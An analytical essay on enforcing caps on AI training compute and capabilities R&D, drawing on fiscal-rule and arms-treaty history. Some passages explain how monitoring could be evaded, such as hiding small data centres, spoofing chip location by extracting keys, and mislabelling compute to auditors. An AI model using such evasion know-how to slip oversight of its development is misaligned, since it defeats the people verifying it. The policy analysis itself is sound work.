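Without an escape clause, a government that has to break a limit in a serious emergency may abandon it altogether. But a loosely written clause lets governments treat ordinary spending as an emergency, as Congress did around 2000. Reuter found no significant effect of escape clauses on compliance. His method counts a year as a breach even when an escape clause applied, so his results can't show whether governments used the clauses properly.

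Switzerland allows extra spending in exceptional circumstances if a majority of all members in both chambers vote for it. Since 2010, the government has normally had six years to make up for such spending in its ordinary budgets. The pandemic added nearly 30 billion francs, and parliament extended the deadline to 2035 because it decided that repaying this in six years would be too painful. Germany's repayment plan for its pandemic borrowing was due to run from 2028 to 2058, so most of the politicians who approved it will have retired before it ends.

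Both countries moved their original repayment dates, so setting a date doesn't guarantee that it will be kept. But the dates did force both parliaments to decide publicly on repayment, which an open-ended exemption can't do. Germany's 2025 exemption for defence has neither an end date nor a maximum. The European defence clause has both, but the Commission has already extended it to energy. A compute treaty that suspended its cap for an emergency could state who decides, how much extra training is allowed and when the permission ends.

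### Simplicity

Voters and journalists can check whether a deficit is below 3% of GDP, but few could calculate a structural balance. This may partly explain why European governments have met the EU's deficit and debt limits more often than its more complicated ones. Till Cordes and colleagues found in a 2015 study, which Reuter summarises, that governments were more likely to comply with spending limits set as specific amounts of money.

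Simple limits also fail. The American deficit targets of 1985 were among the easiest to understand, and the government missed every one. Simplicity is supposed to help mainly through media attention, but Reuter found no significant effect of media attention. A simple limit can also be too rigid, which is a complaint critics make about the EU's 3% limit.

The Swiss debt brake manages this trade-off fairly well. Its estimate of trend GDP is technical, but most people can understand the principle that the government should spend no more than it would collect in a normal year. A clearly defined number matters more than a short formula. Reuter had to exclude some national rules because they set no measurable target, and he noticed that many of them appeared in only one of the two main databases, perhaps because their definitions were unclear. A cap on training compute has the same problem because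 there is no settled answer on which operations to count.

### Do strict limits squeeze investment?

The main objection to strict limits is that they make governments cut the wrong things. A government that has to save money quickly may cut investment first, because voters notice a smaller pension immediately but may not notice an unmaintained bridge for years. After the financial crisis, public investment in EU countries with debts above 90% of GDP was too low for almost a decade to replace worn-out buildings and equipment, according to Blesse and colleagues. But these countries also had less money and, in several cases, trouble borrowing, while countries with low debt invested more under the same EU rules.

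Blesse and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of whether budget limits affect public investment. Twelve found no significant effect on total investment, four found a reduction and two found an increase. *The Economic Consequences of Fiscal Rules* reaches a similar conclusion. The finding of no effect is more convincing because journals tend to prefer significant results. Still, some of the studies may have been too imprecise to detect an effect, and none measured investment minus wear and tear, the figure that critics of underinvestment mostly worry about.

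The review also suggests that rigid limits discourage investment, while limits that exempt investment tend to encourage it. Swiss cantons with balanced-budget rules reduced their deficits and shifted money towards investment, which the rules didn't always cover. Blesse and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may be creative accounting, although the cantons did not cut their running costs to pay for the investment. Gregori found that Italian towns with higher investment also had higher deficits.

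Before the debt brake, Germany had an exemption for investment, which until 2010 let the federal government borrow as much as it invested in normal times. Yet public investment barely covered wear and tear for much of the 2000s, so the debt brake can't be the only cause of Germany's neglected infrastructure. The 2025 fund is supposed to pay for additional projects, but the government could use it for projects it had already planned and spend the savings on something else. The law that set up the fund therefore requires the government to devote at least 10% of its ordinary budget to investment.

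## Can outsiders detect a breach of a training-compute cap?

Nobody can check training compute the way Eurostat checks a government's deficit, by examining the accounts behind it. Regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on figures that developers report themselves (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Outsiders could probably notice a secret run of 10^27 FLOP, because it would take an enormous data centre most of a year, but they would probably miss a run of 10^24 FLOP unless they already knew where almost all the world's AI chips were.

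Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three tasks: preventing the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. All three are easier within one country, where a government can demand cloud companies' billing records, which show how many chips each customer used and for how long. Under a treaty, the government that holds those records may itself be breaching the cap.

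### Which tools are ready?

Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and rated how close each is to use. The table gives the ratings that matter most for a compute cap. "Usable now" means at least a working prototype exists, and "needs research" means the idea is plausible but nobody has built it.

| Tool | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres and chip factories | Usable now |
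| Measuring electricity use | Usable now for rough detection, but needs engineering to identify AI training |
| Restricting chip-making equipment | Usable now |
| Keeping a registry of every AI chip | Needs engineering |
| Checking a chip's location remotely | Needs engineering, and research to make it tamper-resistant |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Needs research |
| Proving afterwards what a training run did | Needs research |
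| Building off-switches into chips | Needs research |
| Requiring several governments to approve each run cryptographically | Speculative |

Existing tools mostly show who has chips and how much electricity they use. The tools a treaty needs most, those that could prove how many operations a developer performed, are the least mature. Even inspection is less ready than the table suggests. Ansari cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, meant to catch a company that is deceiving its auditors. The framework's designers say this level isn't feasible yet.

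### Watching the declared chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a log of what its chips do, and inspectors verify as much of the log as they can. The data centre passes if the unverified chip time is too short for a forbidden run.

With a low cap, inspectors can leave very little unverified. At 40% utilization, a chip with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so a run that reaches a cap of 10^24 FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 900,000 chip-days in a 90-day quarter. Inspectors would have to account for 97% of them to rule out a breach, and even that wouldn't be enough if the company could combine unverified time from several sites or quarters. The same data centre couldn't exceed a cap of 10^27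 FLOP in one quarter, even without inspections.

Inspectors can verify the log by repeating part of the training. The developer saves copies of the model's parameters at intervals during training. An inspector picks an interval, repeats the calculations with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Inspectors need to repeat only a sample, but they need access to the developer's code and data. Both countries would therefore have to trust the data centre where the inspectors work not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

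Power and network measurements reveal less about a developer's secrets. Ansari reports that software using such measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those results came from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer trying to fool it.

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by restricting the connections between chips. During training, chips exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas chips that serve customers mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

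Ansari is more doubtful, because developers are learning to train models with much less communication between computers. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. By the formula in the first section, training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below every proposed cap. The method would have to work at a much larger scale to defeat the restriction, but a treaty that relied on slow connections might not work for long.

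Counting operations on the chip would be more direct. H100s already have such counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and a chip's owner may be able to interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure hardware controls, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. Even if work began now, the controls wouldn't be widespread until 2032 at the earliest.

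Koopmanschap and Barten still expect inspectors to manage this with today's methods. If inspectors can't tell what some of the hardware is doing, they can require the operator to switch it off and then check that it stays off.

### Following new chips

Inspectors would bring new chips under monitoring by following each one from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible because so few companies can make AI chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need. A factory for frontier AI chips would currently be too large and complicated to build in secret.

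If tracking failed, governments could halt production of AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that this would require monitoring only a few key suppliers, and that factories could keep making other chips, such as those for phones.

Experience with export controls is less encouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but *5G CATS* (2026) points out that the controls don't verify where chips end up. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. In the cases *5G CATS* describes, investigators reconstructed the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

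Nvidia chips worth an estimated $1 billion reportedly reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. If they cost $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips, which together could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. They probably went to many buyers, so this doesn't show that any one buyer could have done such a run. A leak of this size could be disastrous under a low cap, even if it would hardly matter under a high one.

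A treaty registry should lose track of fewer chips, because it would follow each one individually and the importing country would have agreed to it. A trusted server could also help verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness is the secret key a chip uses to identify itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

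### Finding chips that nobody declared

If every new chip enters a monitored facility, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten still think this search is the task most likely to fail.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. They expect that researchers could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to a specific facility, though it had looked only for large facilities.

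Satellite images can help find data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a facility's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and gives off so much heat that it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. It can fit into 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In a sample of satellite images, software developed by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones.

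The table combines these findings with the compute formula. For 1,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilization, the calculation is

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

| H100-equivalents | Power | Can outsiders find the facility if nobody hides it? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 7 hours | 289 days |
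| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Usually not from satellite images | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Not from its appearance or power use | 289 days | 790 years |

Satellite images can't be relied on to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because a facility too small to identify in them could break the cap in a month. To reach 10^27 FLOP within a year, a violator would need about 80,000 chips, and a site that large would be hard to miss unless someone had disguised it.

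Electricity records are of some help, but many sites use a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and many factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw heavy power day and night. In the United States alone, millions of businesses use around 0.1 MW. Inspectors would also need the electricity companies to cooperate, which a cheating government could prevent.

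Deliberate concealment makes a breach harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders couldn't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. A hidden site with 100,000 could break even the 10^27 cap in under ten months. One with 10,000 would need eight years, during which an employee might report it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, but a small site has fewer people who could talk.

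These limits are uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000 figure on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also say active concealment is under-researched, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

### Why a low cap depends on tracking chips

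A summary of the paper, *Is a pause enforceable?*, concludes that a pause seems enforceable if a forbidden run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But a cap on operations doesn't set a minimum number of chips, because a violator can use fewer chips for longer. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 29 days on 10,000 chips or 289 days on 1,000. This is why MIRI would monitor groups as small as 17 H100s.

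Such a rule depends on a very thorough census of chips. If inspectors found 99.9% of the 20.2 million chips, they would still miss about 20,000. Those chips together could reach 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half, though 10^27 would take them four years. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, so someone would first have to gather or connect them. Still, 1,000 chips are only 0.005% of the total, and no inspector could guarantee finding every group that small. Tracking gives a low cap its best chance of working, but it probably can't catch every breach.

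Inspections must also be frequent enough to catch a violator before it breaks the cap. *AI Breakout Time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was designed to keep Iran at least a year from having enough material for a bomb. A violator with 1,000 chips could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, so an annual inspection might come eleven months too late. If the violator had 100,000 chips and the cap were 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have more than nine months to notice.

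The time a cheating country needs could shrink during a long pause. Under Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and training allowed only in audited clusters. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that each country's compute would keep growing, so a country that cheated late in the pause could catch up with the frozen frontier faster than one that cheated early. If compute doubled every year, a country secretly using 1% of its compute could finish the same run 16 times faster four years into the pause than at the start.

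### Making chips that can't train

Governments could stop this growth by halting the production of chips capable of training frontier models. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper proposing a halt of about ten years, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They call it a "hardwired pause". Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised the proposal later that month in a newspaper article, *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Under their plan, factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but aren't practical for training new ones. Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available.

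Such chips are possible because running a model differs from training it. When a model generates an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory but does little arithmetic with them. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a GPU, the type of chip most AI companies use, uses less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity at this stage. Training also requires calculating how each parameter should change and storing the new value. Designers could leave out some of the operations needed for this. They could also build an approved model's parameters into the circuits so that nobody could change them.

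Chips built for a single model already exist, but few customers want one because the model will soon be out of date. Eichengreen and colleagues argue that a pause would make them more attractive, since nobody would be releasing better models. General inference-only chips may take longer. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that these chips were one to four years away, and warned that people could repurpose some existing inference chips for training.

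Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, likewise argues that stopping AI means targeting the chips. If a chip can't train AI, inspectors don't need to watch what it does. But this applies only to new chips. Governments would still have to find and monitor the millions of old ones until they were out of use, and Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete census. Inspectors would also have to watch chip factories closely to make sure they produced only permitted designs.

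Fithian told Nautilus that the old chips should be easy to find because they leave long paper trails. A business that spends $10 million on computers, for example, will report the purchase to claim tax relief. Such records are a good way to find chips that belong to ordinary companies, but they are less useful against a government that wants to hide chips, since the government controls its own tax records.

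Fithian also thinks cheating would take too many chips to hide. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and a cheat who wanted a much better model would need even more computing. This argument is strong for a pause at today's frontier but much weaker for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 leftover chips could break in a month. It will also weaken as better training methods reduce the number of chips needed, and Eichengreen and colleagues say the length of the pause depends on how quickly this happens.

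The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other is pausing too. Fithian says that controlling the supply of chips and equipment could slow an unwilling superpower "a lot", but that forcing one to pause would be much harder.

### Cost, intrusion and trade secrets

Monitoring becomes more expensive as the cap falls, because more people have enough chips to exceed it. The hardware needed might add little to the cost. Ansari describes a design that puts 10,000 tiny locks on each chip. The locks stop the chip from working unless its owner regularly renews a licence, and they would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

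A hardwired pause would have much greater drawbacks, because it would also prevent useful training. Eichengreen and colleagues would allow some training-capable chips in internationally governed centres, where scientists could use them for declared research. They also say in the English version of their article, published by Mint, that developers of existing models could become "privileged monopolists" unless governments regulated them. But serving customers need not become more expensive. Yuan and Long note that buyers who need a GPU's memory currently pay for arithmetic capacity they barely use. An inference chip would still need some of that capacity, since reading a long question takes much more arithmetic than writing each word of the answer.

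AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human inspectors would be enough to monitor a slowdown, without the years of research into less intrusive monitoring that some critics say must come first. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. Scher and Thiergart similarly say that more access can often replace technology that isn't ready.

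This would probably make it hard for a known company to hide a large run, but it wouldn't reveal an undeclared site. It also requires companies to let a rival country's officials read their correspondence, which might be harder to achieve than better technology. Off-switches are even more sensitive, because whoever controls them could disable another country's chips. Ansari thinks many governments would refuse to give anyone that power. Researchers have suggested requiring several countries to agree before anyone could use the switches, but haven't worked out how this would work in practice.

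Inspectors can count chips, measure electricity and restrict connections without access to a company's code, which makes trade secrets easier to protect. Secure areas inside chips could eventually let inspectors verify a training run without seeing the code or data. But Ansari reports that current GPUs can't do this for work spread across several chips, and a frontier run uses thousands.

He also argues that monitoring hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable. It could instead show that someone had tampered with it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use. This is a more realistic goal, though inspectors couldn't learn from a broken seal how much training had taken place. Inference-only chips would let AI companies keep more of their secrets, but inspectors would have to examine the chips' designs, which chip companies also want to protect.

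## Can the split of a company's compute between capabilities and safety be audited?

To enforce a limit on the share of compute used for capabilities R&D, someone has to sort a company's computing jobs by purpose, because the number of operations a data centre performed doesn't show what they were for. Dean and Larsen, who work with the AI Futures Project, published a detailed plan for this, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures, in November 2026. They think auditors could measure the split with an error of about 6%, but say they published the plan quickly and aren't very confident in any of its details.

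### From a log to a published share

Each company would keep a database of all its computing, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Each entry would show who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. For research, the company would also record the code, the data, and any AI agent that started the job. For customer requests, it would record the model, the amount of text, and whether the conversation was later used for training.

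A newer chip does more computation per hour than an older one, so the company would convert all its chip-hours into H100-equivalents. Suppose safety researchers use 100,000 hours on H100s, while capabilities researchers use 100,000 hours on chips that are 2.5 times as fast. Safety's share is 50% in raw hours but only 29% after conversion. The right conversion ratio depends on whether the chips are training a model or running one, so Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish the ratios they use.

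AI classifiers and human reviewers would then label each job as serving customers, checking for misuse with classifiers, capabilities R&D, or other R&D. Chips that are broken, held in reserve or not yet in use would count as idle. The company would publish each category's share of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of discrepancies its auditor couldn't resolve.

Dean and Larsen would also require descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities R&D, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute reported as outside capabilities R&D were really used for capabilities, there would be about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) that the sample included at least one mislabelled project. If only 2% were, the chance would be 45% for a single report, but a year of reports would almost certainly include one. This works only if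 readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the company would presumably write.

The disclosure would start in the framework that California's SB 53 requires. Dean and Larsen want to move it as soon as possible to a document that carries more serious liability, such as a company's financial statements. They expect executives would then check the numbers more carefully themselves, to avoid signing something false.

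### What a cap would change

The table shows how the company in Dean and Larsen's invented example, mentioned earlier, would shift its compute away from capabilities.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
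| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total counted as capabilities** | **66%** | **20%** |

The total includes small experiments as well as large training runs. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this matters because researchers would keep improving their algorithms if a law only delayed training runs. The next permitted run could then bring a sudden jump in ability, and other countries could steal the improvements before anyone had used them.

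Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, by about a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose a company would otherwise use 66% of its compute for capabilities, and its total compute quadruples every year. The cap cuts its capabilities compute by a factor of 4.4, and growth makes up for the cut after

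$$\frac{\ln(66/15)}{\ln 4} \approx 1.07 \text{ years},$$

or about 13 months. If compute only doubled every year, the delay would be twice as long.

This calculation assumes that progress depends only on how much compute currently goes to capabilities. A company under a cap would probably drop its least promising experiments first, which would shorten the delay. But slower research in 2027 would lengthen the delay by leaving the company with worse algorithms in 2028. A leading company that wasn't under the cap could remove most of the delay.

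Dean and Larsen think even a full year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty.

### What does an error of 6% mean?

A company that only has to publish how it splits its compute has little to gain from cheating. A cap would give it a reason to cheat, and Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would then be inadequate. Lifland explains that auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see matches the company's account and that the company has no other compute. Hidden chips are hard to rule out, and a company could also get capabilities work done on someone else's chips.

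Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This could mean 6% of the declared figure or six percentage points of the company's total compute. The table applies both readings to a company that declares 15%, with the delay calculated as above.

| Size of the error | Highest true share | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 13 months |
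| 6% of the declared figure | 15.9% | 12 months |
| 6 percentage points | 21% | 10 months |

Percentage points seem more likely. The amount of compute a company can hide or mislabel doesn't shrink just because it declares a small share for capabilities. An auditor under pressure also probably couldn't measure the share to within 0.9 points when the categories are uncertain.

A cap could still be mostly effective with an error of six points. A regulator that wanted to keep the true share below 15% could set the cap at 9%. But the same error would make a low floor on safety spending nearly useless, because a company that declared 5% for safety might be spending nothing on it.

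### Where does safety end and capabilities begin?

Dean and Larsen's rule counts work with "any positive capabilities effects" as capabilities work. But they define other R&D as work with "minimal" benefits for capabilities, and add that the exact definition isn't very important as long as companies can't use the exempt compute for large gains. "Any" is a much stricter standard than "minimal", and the choice between them would change how a lot of research is classified.

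Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by studying its internal calculations, shows the difference. Most of it would probably count as other R&D if small benefits for capabilities are allowed, but it sometimes helps people build better models. Anthropic's researchers found that language models contain "induction heads", components that continue patterns from earlier in a text. In 2022, researchers mostly at Stanford used this idea when designing H3, a type of language model meant to process long texts more efficiently. An auditor classifying Anthropic's research could hardly have predicted this use.

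Instruction-following training clearly improves a model's capabilities. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 had more than 100 times as many parameters. But this was also alignment research, and Jan Leike, who later co-led the Superalignment team, was a coauthor. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, similar research would have to share the compute allowed by the 15% cap with everything else the cap covers.

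Customer traffic that a company later uses for training also counts as capabilities, so the totals in the table are 66% and 20% rather than 64% and 19%. A company might decide to train on a conversation months after it reported the compute as customer service, and would then have to correct its old reports. It also keeps no transcripts for customers who have asked it not to retain their data, so auditors would need other evidence about that traffic.

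The strict rule discourages safety research that also makes models more useful. But it puts mixed projects under the cap, so a company can't exempt them by pointing to some safety benefit.

Governments have escaped budget limits by relabelling their spending. The US spending caps of 2011 didn't apply to war funding, and the Defense Department used that funding for much more than wars. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2018 that, since 2006, an average of more than $50 billion a year in war funding had paid for activities that would continue after the wars. For fiscal 2020 the department requested almost $165 billion in war funding. It stated in its budget documents that $98 billion of this was for ordinary needs and was included there to comply with the caps. Congress raised the caps instead of approving this arrangement.

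The Defense Department openly described this relabelling, so nobody had to uncover it. But Congress and the president together decided what counted as war funding, and both often wanted to spend more on defence than the caps allowed. An auditor of an AI company's compute would have less reason to accept relabelling, unless the company paid the auditor and could replace it.

### Avoiding the line

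The AI Futures Project had already suggested a way around the classification problem in August 2026. Under its proposal, at least 25% of a company's compute would go to safety, and auditors would check that the company had published all the code and results from that research, with limited exceptions. They wouldn't have to decide whether the research was about safety. A company could still use this compute to improve capabilities, but its rivals would get the improvements too.

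This is simpler than judging every project, but publishing a capabilities advance could speed up the whole industry, including companies outside the country. Some safety research, such as tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon, may also be too dangerous to publish. The rule therefore needs exceptions, and companies would probably try to use them for whatever they least wanted to share.

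The same post proposes that companies wait some time after finishing a model, perhaps nine months, before using it for AI R&D. That is at least three times the wait Amodei later proposed. The post also suggests that outside assessors could eventually enforce a limit on risk, for example less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month from each company. A company that stayed just below this limit could still create a risk of about 11% over a year.

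Both options would still require compute accounting. Lifland points out that enforcing a wait means checking that nobody is using a restricted model on any of the company's chips. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's post raise another problem with the wait. It's hard to say when a model's training has ended, because a company may keep adjusting the model long after the main run.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company uses for internal R&D. If safety research counted towards the total, auditors would mainly need to distinguish compute used for research from compute used to serve customers. But safety teams would then compete with capabilities teams for limited compute, which went badly for OpenAI's Superalignment team.

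### Waiting for a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI R&D are likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, setting thresholds for them. Only companies that passed a threshold would get government incentives to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, or doing research that makes AI safer or society better able to cope with it.

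The argument for waiting is that a cap would delay useful technology, including new medicines, to prevent a danger that might not appear. IFP considers the evidence of faster progress mixed. Anthropic's tests suggest capabilities have grown faster since its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants companies to start slowing down as soon as possible.

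It may be hard to tell when a company has passed a threshold. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a September 2026 podcast episode, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier of AI. If he's right, a rule that depends on measuring it will lead to disputes just when a quick decision is needed. A fixed cap on the share of compute used for capabilities avoids that measurement, though auditors would still have to classify research as capabilities or safety.

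The government would also need reliable compute accounts when a company crossed the threshold. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of IFP's report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that companies share more about how far they have automated their research, but doesn't recommend requiring this by law. A company that chose not to share would have less reason to build detailed accounts in advance. IFP wants work to start now on the technology for checking such accounts. It recommends that the government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, and that Congress give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year.

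### Could anyone require it?

The AI Futures Project wrote in August that the US government could already require companies to slow down with essentially no further preparation. One reader replied that no federal statute mentions compute allocation, and that the emergency powers in the Defense Production Act are meant to increase factory production, not reduce it. The reader estimated that a new law and the rules to implement it would take four to six years. As another reader pointed out, Congress passed emergency laws within days after September 11 and during the pandemic, but detailed definitions of capabilities research would be much harder to write that quickly than an order to stop training.

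Other readers worried that a company would withdraw its auditors' access just when an audit was about to restrict its training. One reader compared this with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter and can arrive unannounced. Auditors checking how a company splits its compute would need the same right, because the company would be most tempted to cheat when the cap began to limit its training.

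A 15% cap also raises the fear of losing to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, which is less than the year's delay Dean and Larsen hope for. But it concludes that the United States would probably lose only part of its lead if compute were limited. Chinese companies are short of chips, and they learn a great deal from American models, so they would also slow down to some extent.

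In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If American companies used 15% of their compute for capabilities and Chinese companies used 66% of theirs, the United States would still have about twice as much compute working on capabilities. But Parrack also considers that China might be able to pool its compute while the United States couldn't. If American compute were divided equally among four companies, each would have about half as much for capabilities as a single Chinese project.

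## What makes states keep a limit that no court can enforce?

A worldwide cap on training compute would bind governments that have no authority above them. The International Court of Justice can generally hear only cases that both sides accept, and the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council. States have still kept some numerical limits for a decade or more, usually for as long as breaking the limits would have hurt them more than it helped. When that changed, most governments openly left the agreements instead of cheating on a large scale.

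### What can replace a court

The simplest replacement for a court is reciprocity. Each side keeps the limit because, if it cheats, the other may stop keeping it too. As with the two companies in the earlier payoff table, this works only if the other side notices the cheating. The other side must also have time to catch up before the cheater gains a decisive advantage.

Whether states keep a limit also depends on whom retaliation against a violation hurts. If Japan builds extra battleships, the United States can build more of its own, which leaves Japan no better off. But if Canada emits too much carbon dioxide, a country that responds by emitting more harms everyone, including itself. Resuming training after a rival breaks a compute cap could resemble either case. It restores the balance if the danger is that the rival gains a military lead, but makes things worse if the danger is that nobody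 can control a superintelligence.

Members of a treaty can also withhold benefits from outsiders, for example by trading certain goods only among themselves. Suppose a limit costs a country *c*, and access to each member's market is worth *t*. With *n* members, joining pays if

$$n \times t > c.$$

If *c* is 3 and *t* is 0.1, a state gains by joining once there are more than 30 members. The first members are therefore the hardest to recruit. The economist Scott Barrett has explained the success of the ozone treaty in much this way.

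Finally, a coalition can punish a country with sanctions or force. But penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, so each may prefer to let others impose them. These countries may also have other reasons to stay friendly with the offender, as European ministers may when they vote on one another's fines.

### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of the five strongest navies.

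| Country | Battleships and battlecruisers (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

These limits required real restraint. In 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan all had large battleships under construction or on order, and Japan was spending almost a third of its national budget on its navy. The treaty named dozens of ships that the parties had to scrap.

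The signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 broadly kept to its battleship totals until it ended, although it provided for no inspections. A battleship took several years to build in a shipyard that was hard to hide, so rivals would have had time to respond to a large breach. Small breaches were harder to detect. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons, and several Italian and Japanese cruisers exceeded that limit by more than 10%. The British discovered one of them when the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* came to Gibraltar for repairs.

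Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. It accepted 60% partly because the United States could have outbuilt it in an open race, and partly because the Americans and British agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. By the 1930s, many Japanese naval officers considered the ratio humiliating and dangerous. Any party could end the treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, though it could not end before the close of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons; the treaty had limited battleships to 35,000.

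### Nuclear warheads

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and 700 deployed launchers (missiles and bombers). It also limited each side to 800 launchers in total, deployed or not. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this third limit was meant to stop either side from quickly expanding its deployed force with spare launchers. The table shows figures the two governments exchanged.

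| | Limit | US, 2011 | US, 2018 | US, 2022 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2018 | Russia, 2022 |
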